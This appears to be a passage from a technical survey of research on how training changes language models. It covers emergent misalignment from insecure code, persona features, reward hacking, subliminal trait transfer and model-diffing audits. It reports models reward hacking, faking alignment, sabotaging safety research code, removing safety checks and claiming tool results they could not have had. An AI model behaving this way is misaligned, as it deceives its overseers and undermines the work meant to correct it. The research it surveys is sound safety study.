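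They then calculated what share of the gap between the two models the steering closed, using the same formula as for activation patching. These are the results on MATH-500, in per cent. The ORZ models come from RL applied directly to a base model, and the R1-Distill models from distillation.

| Reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
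| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83 |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15 |

Across three benchmarks, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four RL models. The paper gives 11% for distillation, though its figures for the four distilled models average about 8%. Including QwQ-32B, which was trained both ways, raises that average to 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. This agrees with the pass@k results.

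The method steered only 5–12% of tokens in the RL pairs, and its effect depended on the choice of vector. In the two pairs used for controls, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, picking categories at random recovered 20–28%, and random vectors made the base model perform worse.

Still, the base model relied on the reasoning model, which processed every word as the base model wrote it and determined when to steer and with which vector. Recognizing when a calculation needs checking may be a large part of reasoning well, so one could fairly call the timing itself a new ability. On MATH-500 and a similar set of problems, steering closed 83–107% of the gap for the two smallest RL models but only 49–60% for those with 7 and 32 billion weights. RL may have taught the larger models something new, or a dozen vectors may be too crude to close the rest of the gap. All four RL models started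 from Qwen2.5, the family in which uninformative rewards also raised scores, so repeating the experiment with Llama or OLMo would be valuable.

### Editing 131,072 weights by hand

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported a large gain in a small reasoning model's mathematics without further training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights directly. Astra could inspect the weights with Python and run the model on practice problems, but it could not compute gradients. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the most successful attempt took 20.3 hours and used 50 rounds of evaluation, each with up to hundreds of examples.

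Astra found that the model often repeated itself until it ran out of room. This happened on 93% of MATH-500 problems, even with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra compared the model's activations on repetitive and normal text to find a direction u associated with repetition. It then edited the output weights of 64 neurons in each of two layers:

new W = W − 6u(uᵀW)

Each column of W is the pattern of 1,024 numbers that one neuron adds to the running sum, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Replacing the 6 with a 1 would remove these neurons' output along u. The 6 instead multiplies that output by −5, which pushes the model away from repetition. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, point out that this is equivalent to a known form of steering whose strength depends on the current activations. They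 also note that Astra had been told in its prompt that looping might be a problem.

After the edit, only 33.1% of answers hit the token limit. The MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the score on school word problems rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. In two attempts with smaller budgets, Astra failed to stop most of the loops, and MATH-500 scores reached only 12.3% and 14.1%. Maier (2026) cautions in *Weight-Space Programming* that there was only one attempt at each budget, so it is unknown how much results would vary between attempts.

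Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit let the model finish answers it could already work out. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that a user who repeated their experiment found a much simpler way to do that. The user switched off the model's thinking mode, in which it writes long reasoning before it answers. Qwen ships this model with the mode off and warns that it is prone to loops. With thinking off, the unedited model scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how one counts the answers. In another user's test with thinking off, the edited model scored 2.2 points lower than the unedited one.

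Takehi and colleagues had also tried Astra on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, and it raised the model's score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Such a small gain would be expected if Astra had improved Qwen's score by stopping loops. But Gemma is also a third of the Qwen model's size and much weaker at mathematics even without loops, so it may have been harder to improve.

Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, checked the comparison more carefully, with four answers to each MATH-500 problem:

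| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Accuracy (%) | Answers finished (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking on | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| Unedited, thinking on, more random sampling | 17.6 | 18.0 |
| Unedited, thinking off | 48.6 | 85.9 |
| Edited, thinking on | 51.7 | 69.1 |

Switching thinking off therefore gives (48.6 − 7.6) / (51.7 − 7.6) = 93% of the edit's gain. Raising the token limit to 81,920 hardly helped the unedited model, which scored 9.6%.

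Yang and colleagues then looked for problems that only the edited model could solve. They gave the unedited model 32 attempts at each problem, using eight ways of stopping loops without changing its weights. On the problems where it had always looped before, 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers were to problems that the unedited model solved at least once in those attempts. This is weak evidence that the edit added no new ability, because the figure was almost the same, 97.2–97.4%, for copies of the model that had been distilled from a much larger one and should have gained some ability.

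So they also counted the problems that each version could solve outside that set, allowing each the same number of finished answers. The edited model solved 21 fewer than the unedited model with thinking off on MATH-500, and 18 fewer on school word problems. The distilled copies solved 13 more on the word problems, so the method can detect a new ability at least there. The edit did make single answers more reliable. With one attempt per problem, it beat the best of the eight fixes by 3.1 points on MATH-500 and 9.3 on the word problems, although voting among several answers with thinking off did as well using no more tokens.

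Ordinary training can stop the loops with an even smaller change. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) trained 140 of the model's weights on correct answers that the model had written itself with thinking off. This raised its score with thinking on to 39.0%, under a limit of only 4,096 tokens. When a model gains this much from training 140 weights on its own answers, the mathematics must already have been in the other weights. A small edit doesn't prove elicitation in general, but here the low score had a known cause that had little to do with mathematics.

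### Longer tasks and larger training runs

Developers now use far more RL than any of these studies did, on larger models and on tasks that take many more steps. At that length, the line between eliciting an ability and adding one becomes hard to draw. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the result, its chance of success is

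0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 38,000. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the chance becomes 0.99^100 ≈ 37%. With 128 attempts, the base model would still almost certainly fail, so pass@128 would count the task as a new ability. Yet RL has only made the model more reliable at steps that it could already do. On short problems, the same improvement would look like elicitation.

In a larger run, training on easier problems may also bring some harder ones within reach, and the model can then earn rewards on those. A run of 300 steps leaves little time for this, and a weak base model has few abilities to build on. The small-model studies are good evidence that a higher score can come entirely from abilities the model already had, but they don't show how much a long run would improve a model. To find out, researchers would need to save checkpoints throughout a large run and test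 each one on the separate steps of a task as well as on the whole task.

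## How training on insecure code changed behaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning a model on programming can change its other behaviour more than developers expect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, and the model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They named this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

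In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asked for help with a Python task and the assistant replied with code that contained a vulnerability. The user had not asked for the vulnerability, and the assistant did not mention it. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, Nature Asia's press note on the version that *Nature* published in January 2026.

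To find out what else had changed, Betley and colleagues asked both the fine-tuned GPT-4o and the original model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded garbled text. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model gave none.

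That 20% depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The fine-tuned model also differs from a jailbroken one, which goes along with harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models like this one can still refuse direct requests for harm while giving harmful answers to innocent questions.

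Betley and colleagues used two control datasets to find out what in the training data mattered. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Insecure code alone therefore can't be enough to cause the misalignment, since the model also learned to write it from the second control dataset. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because it determines whether the answer implies bad intentions.

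This control has not held up as well in other models. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they worded the questions like the training prompts, with a note about a class and legitimate purposes, the rate rose to 7.1%. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. It gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version, the reverse of the original result.

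### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein replicated the result on GPT-4o and repeated the experiment on 12 open models. They trained one version of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentences. The figures below show how much lower the version trained on insecure code scored on an alignment scale from 0 to 10, in two runs with different random seeds.

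| Model | Weights (billions) | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

Only the first two models had a statistically significant drop in both runs. The last three had a significant drop only in the second, and the other seven showed no effect. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that consistent misalignment needs more than 200 billion weights, which may be true of insecure code with their training settings but isn't a general threshold. According to Nature Asia, the *Nature* paper also reports the effect in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights, and training on bad advice misaligns much smaller models.

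They also argue that the misalignment comes from training for too long. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically significant. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint came at step 8 of 40, which is a real gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned. But in three of the seven runs it came at step 28 or later, and models at these checkpoints may already have been misaligned by an amount too small to reach significance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as the training loss fell, so stopping early probably works partly because the model learns less.

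### How a sparse autoencoder works

None of these scores explain why a lesson about code should affect a conversation about boredom. OpenAI researchers looked for the reason in GPT-4o's activations, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock. It first computes how active each feature i is:

f_i = max(0, e_i · h + b_i)

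It then rebuilds the activation from the features' directions d_i:

ĥ = c + Σ f_i d_i

The lists e_i, d_i and c and the numbers b_i are all learned. A common training loss has two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes the SAE to use few features, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each d_i has a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activities smaller.

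Suppose that h is (3, 4), c is zero, λ is 0.1, and the SAE has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild h exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The losses are

two features: 0 + 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7

one feature: 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

so training favours the single feature. If (0.6, 0.8) is active mainly on sarcastic text, researchers will label it "sarcasm".

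The label is the researchers' interpretation, and the SAE's training doesn't guarantee that the model uses the direction. Barez and colleagues also note that some SAE features never activate, some duplicate each other or split one concept into several, and a second SAE trained from a different random start may find different features. For these reasons, researchers usually test a feature by steering with it.

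### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training on wrong answers in other subjects has a similar effect to training on insecure code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with right and wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any one subject made it broadly misaligned, more so than training on insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to get money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

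They then trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o as it processed pretraining text. To find the features behind the misalignment, they did the following:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
2. They took the top 1,000 and steered the original GPT-4o with each one.
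3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts on which those ten features were most active.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues called the toxic persona feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Several other features were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, while subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison.

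Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. When the fine-tuning data contain bad advice, the model can lower its loss by imitating a character who gives bad advice more strongly. That character also has views on politics and crime, so the model expresses those too. On this account, fine-tuning redirects an ability the base model already had, much as Prakash and colleagues argued in the case of tracking objects in boxes.

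An experiment with reinforcement learning supports this. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is a single number and can't convey a detailed description of a villain. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

The steering results are somewhat less impressive than they look, because the researchers chose the ten features by their effect on the same 44 prompts. The features also worked in reverse on several models, which strengthens the results. But no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of behaviour. For instance, steering with the toxic persona produced more advice to break the law but not more factual errors.

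Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model with one of these features made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for likely sources of the features and retrieved many stories about villains and domination. This result fits the persona explanation, but such a search can't prove that a model would lack the features without those stories.

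### A misalignment direction shared across models

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent, and models with as few as 0.5 billion weights also showed the effect. A rank-1 LoRA update to a single weight matrix was enough to produce it.

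With rank 1, the update from the LoRA section becomes

ΔWx = α(a · x)b

where a and b are lists of trained numbers. Whatever the input x, the update adds a multiple of the same direction b, and a · x determines how much. Such an adapter is close to a steering vector whose strength depends on the text.

In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues computed a steering vector from one fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding the vector to the original model made it misaligned, and removing the vector from models trained on other datasets made them more aligned. Nadaf later compared the three published models and found that their directions had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 by chance.

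A shared direction is good evidence that different kinds of bad advice have much the same effect inside a model. It is weaker evidence about bad behaviour in general, because language models wrote all three datasets from similar instructions, so part of the direction could reflect how such text is written. Turner and colleagues also reported that the adapter's direction turns suddenly during training, around the time misalignment appears. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-1 adapter on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. They saw one such turn in the first phase and none later, so the turn is not a reliable sign of misalignment.

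### How completely further training reverses it

Reversing the misalignment took little data. Wang and colleagues continued training their insecure-code model on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

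Some quick recoveries may come from the form of the new data. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 examples of good financial advice were enough to realign a model, which then resisted a second round of bad advice. But their good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, much of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

A recovered model can also stay misaligned in situations that resemble its training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers, then asked it the usual eight questions. It gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. But when they used a system prompt to request every answer as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. They also trained GPT-4o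 on poisonous fish recipes and harmless recipes for other dishes. It answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" normally, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the road trip was changed to a fishing trip.

Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After 10,000 helpful examples, the rate with the Python prompt fell to 0.41%, which is small but still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

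### Reward hacking and the wording of the prompt

Few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but many train models with RL on programming tasks that have flawed tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told a model about ways to cheat, through a prompt or additional training documents, and then trained it on real programming environments that allowed cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be aligned. When they asked it to work on the code for their safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

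The researchers could prevent most of this by changing the prompt during training, a method called inoculation prompting. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its misalignment on other tests was 75–90% lower. As with the educational version of the insecure code, the behaviour is the same and only its apparent meaning differs.

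Wang and colleagues found a milder version of the effect. GPT-4o and o3-mini models that had learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% for misalignment on the main open-ended questions. But they more often claimed results from tools they couldn't use and more often removed safety checks to make a system faster. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature also became more active.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated the Anthropic result with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those trained with an inoculation prompt stayed about as aligned as models that never cheated. Another 2026 replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

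Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message before RL began, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating and defended that view in debates. Yet after RL, its misalignment scores were 0.37–0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25–0.36 for models that had not been trained on the documents. Part of the gap comes from one test on which the documents had raised misalignment before RL started, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that test. A model's stated view of cheating is evidently a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will affect it.

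Inoculation prompts can also become triggers for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that told it to answer wrongly. When they tested it on unrelated questions with the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The second figure is probably more relevant to Anthropic's setting, because in RL a model trains on its own answers, though these experiments used supervised training.

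A model can also learn to cheat before RL begins. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that when 1% of supervised fine-tuning examples showed cheating, the behaviour came back during later RL and spread to other kinds of task.

### Traits that pass through number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can also pass between models through data that look meaningless, whereas in all of the experiments above, a person reading the training data could see that something was wrong with it. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards.

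A teacher model fine-tuned on insecure code also passed on its misalignment through numbers, even though the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Putting the same numbers in a model's prompt did not transmit the trait, so transmission seems to require changing the model's weights.

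The effect generally appeared only when the student and teacher started from the same model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, but an OpenAI developer told the researchers that those two share a starting point. If the numbers contained a hidden message about owls, any capable model should have picked it up. Cloud and colleagues instead explain the effect by how gradient steps work.

Suppose that the teacher and student both start with weights θ₀. The teacher takes a small step to acquire a trait:

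θ_T = θ₀ + εΔ

where Δ is the direction that most quickly lowers the loss for the trait. Let J describe how the model's outputs on some unrelated input, such as a number sequence, change with its weights. The teacher's outputs on that input then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, it moves by

s = ηε JᵀJΔ

The overlap between the two steps is

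Δ · s = ηε ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student towards the trait, or at worst leaves the trait unchanged. If the student has different starting weights, the gap between their outputs is no longer εJΔ and the argument fails.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained the student only on images of random noise, to copy some extra outputs of the teacher that were unrelated to digits. The student still classified over half of real digits correctly if it had the same starting weights as the teacher.

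The argument doesn't establish how strong the effect should be over a long training run. It also assumes a teacher whose weights have changed, while the owl-loving teacher was only given a prompt. These gaps matter because the effect is fragile in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that in a Qwen model the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, weaker at very low and very high ones, and absent with full fine-tuning.

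The transmission of traits also depended on the system prompt. In one test, the trait was a love of wolves and the training prompt identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt identified it as Qwen. Most of the effect came from what the LoRA update did at the model's name in the prompt. The paper's title is probably too strong, since the digit networks transmitted traits without LoRA, but a trait that disappears when the name changes is unlikely to spread far by accident.

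Subliminal learning can't be the main cause of emergent misalignment, even though language models told to behave badly wrote most of the datasets. Subliminal traits rarely pass between different model families, but text written by GPT-4o and Claude misaligns Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Zhang and colleagues also found broad misalignment in models trained on chemistry answers that people had posted on Stack Exchange. The answers with the most downvotes caused more of it than those with the most upvotes.

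### Rival explanations of the spread

The upvoted answers raise the simpler possibility that any further training weakens a model's safety training and exposes the behaviour underneath. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more of their alignment, which fits this explanation. But Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version, and training on correct answers made neither version broadly misaligned. Weakened safety training may contribute to the problem, but it can't account for these results.

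Nadaf distinguishes two further explanations. The first is that a model infers from bad answers what kind of author it is imitating, and applies that conclusion everywhere. This is close to the persona explanation of Wang and colleagues, and to the Bayesian account of in-context learning, except that the inference happens through changes to the weights instead of through a prompt. The second is that training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour. The two explanations make different predictions about spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects. The first predicts more misalignment, because an author who is wrong about medicine, money, sport and code looks more generally bad than one who is wrong only about medicine.

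Nadaf tested this with the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, and spreading the examples over four subjects did increase misalignment. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf had also found a small set of directions along which the model's activations differ depending on whether the prompt describes the same speaker as reckless or careful. Blocking these directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the directions Nadaf had found to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

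These results favour the persona explanation, but blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. A model that hasn't learned to give bad advice has nothing to generalise, so the drop to zero doesn't show that the directions make the behaviour spread. The study also covers only one model.

Zhang and colleagues describe 2026 work by Soligo and colleagues that may explain why a model doesn't learn to give bad advice in only one subject. The work found that the broad solution, misalignment across subjects, is easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules, and none clearly reduced misalignment while fitting the training data equally well. This is compatible with the persona explanation, since a ready-made character could be what makes the broad solution easy to reach.

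*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct instead of moving it towards a bad character. To test this, the paper proposes training a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in the voice of various characters as it did before fine-tuning. If the assistant still became misaligned, a general loss of this ability could not be the reason.

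Any of these tests needs a better measure than a single overall rate of misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed a lot in which behaviours had changed. Domingues and colleagues also point out that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods, so nobody has compared the explanations directly. The most useful next experiment would probably be to repeat Nadaf's with a weaker block that lets the model learn the bad advice. If the model then gave bad advice only on the subject it was trained on, that would be strong evidence that the persona directions cause bad advice to spread to other subjects.

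## Finding out what a fine-tuned model was trained on

Unlike the researchers who studied emergent misalignment, an auditor may not know what data a model was fine-tuned on, and the model may rarely show its new behaviours in conversation. Model diffing looks for these behaviours by comparing the model's internals with those of another version, usually the one from before fine-tuning. To test a diffing method, researchers need models whose changes they already know. They make these by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a model on a single subject or behaviour. Researchers call the results model organisms, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

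In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried a simple method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that a cake should bake at 450°F. Six had become broadly misaligned after being trained on bad advice, six had learned to hint at a secret word without revealing it, and one had picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.

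### Subtracting one model's activations from the other's

The method has four steps:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At a layer halfway through, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the results separately for each of the first five tokens. Call such an average δ.
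3. Translate δ into words.
4. Add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests.

Patchscope, the tool that worked best for step 3, gives the model a prompt of the form "x → x, y → y, ?" and replaces the activation at the final token with a multiple of δ. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repeating words, the model tends to output a word for whatever the inserted activation represents. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model and what it had learned. For one model trained on cake facts, the top token was "Culinary".

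Steering with δ made most of the models write text much like their training data. When the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model wrote about a "cozy cat coffee", and a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

To measure how useful these clues were, Minder and colleagues gave them to GPT-5, which acted as an auditor and tried to work out what each model had learned. It could also send a few prompts to both versions of the model. A second auditor saw only the models' ordinary answers, but could send up to 50 prompts. Another language model graded the auditors' conclusions from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of models on which each auditor reached a given grade.

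| Auditor | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 required only the general subject, such as baking, while higher grades required details, such as the particular false facts. So the differences usually revealed the subject but seldom everything the model had learned from fine-tuning. For the models trained on bad advice, an auditor could earn a 2 by naming the subject without noticing that the advice was bad. For three of those six models, the differences alone reliably revealed that something was wrong.

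Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always being ready for baking, whatever the input. To test this, they removed the change along δ and kept the rest of the fine-tuned model's activation:

new h = h_ft + ((h_base − h_ft) · u) u

where h_base and h_ft are the two models' activations on the same text and u is δ scaled to length 1. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary web text, much as the LoRA models did when Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened their intruder dimensions. The third, a small Gemma model, got slightly worse on web text, but replacing other directions had a similar effect, so its result is hard to interpret.

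### Whether the test models are too easy

If narrow data cause the trace, adding ordinary data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues added web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even 4,000 pieces of web text weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000, no auditor's average grade was above 2. In a small Llama model, 4,000 pieces removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

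Ordinary post-training uses many kinds of data, so it may not leave traces this easy to read. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. They also compared some of the fine-tuned chat models with the base models from before chat training, so the difference included everything the models had learned in chat training too. The auditor still identified the false facts about as well as before. The method is evidently very good at finding narrow training, but explaining what ordinary post-training did is a much harder problem.

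Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects how easy a habit is to find. They trained versions of two models, each with about a billion weights, to have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They trained each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the resulting versions showed it about equally often, since a stronger habit might be easier to find however it was trained.

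The most realistic of the seven recipes repeated OLMo-2's original preference training, with part of the data changed to favour the habit. The other six added a separate round of training to a finished assistant. The researchers also trained "student" models on answers written by "teacher" models that already had the habit. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher, to avoid subliminal learning.

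One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right habit 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time for their students. The rate was 10.8% for models trained with the realistic recipe and 6.0% for students whose teachers had learned the habit from a separate round of preference training. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often have an unnatural style that leaves traces in the model, whereas the habit reaches a student only through its teacher's ordinary answers.

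Mixing in ordinary data had no consistent effect here. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, with equal amounts of both kinds of data, the oracle's accuracy with mixing was substantially lower in two, higher in two and about the same in four. This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, who found that mixing weakened the trace. But they kept the number of false documents fixed and let the strength of the false beliefs vary, so part of the weakening may reflect weaker learning. The two studies also used different tools. When Szablewski and colleagues translated activation differences directly into tokens, mixing did tend to weaken the signal.

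The seven recipes also ranked differently depending on the habit, the tool and the base model. Submarine models trained on synthetic text were harder to read than those trained on existing text. Shuffling the order of the data had little effect, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the other differences. These were small models with harmless habits, and a large model's deception might leave different traces. But a tool that succeeds on one set of model organisms clearly could fail on another set with the same habits.

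### Crosscoders

An average difference is also a crude summary. It suits a model that always leans slightly towards baking, but it can miss a change that appears only on certain inputs, and it blends several changes into one direction. A crosscoder tries to separate them. It is a sparse autoencoder that two models share, with one list of feature activities f_i but a separate set of directions for each model:

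base model: â = Σ f_i d_i^base

fine-tuned model: b̂ = Σ f_i d_i^ft

Here â and b̂ are the crosscoder's reconstructions of the two models' activations, a and b. After training it, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions:

R_i = ‖d_i^base‖ / (‖d_i^base‖ + ‖d_i^ft‖)

If R is about 0.5, both models use the feature. If R is close to 0, only the fine-tuned model seems to use the feature, so fine-tuning appears to have created it.

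That appearance can be wrong. Early crosscoders kept the number of active features low with a penalty on activity, as in an ordinary sparse autoencoder:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + ‖b − b̂‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i^base‖ + ‖d_i^ft‖)

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, cite earlier work by Minder and others that found two errors from this penalty, shrinkage and decoupling. Shrinkage can erase a concept's weaker direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 1 and that a concept contributes 0.4 to the base model's activations and 3 to the fine-tuned model's. If the crosscoder reconstructs a true contribution s as u, it pays (s − u)² + λu. This is smallest at u = s − λ/2, or at zero if that value is negative:

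base model: 0.4 − 0.5 is negative, so u = 0

fine-tuned model: u = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5

R is then 0, and the feature looks new even though fine-tuning only strengthened it. Anyone studying whether adaptation builds new mechanisms or redirects old ones would wrongly conclude that it had built a new one.

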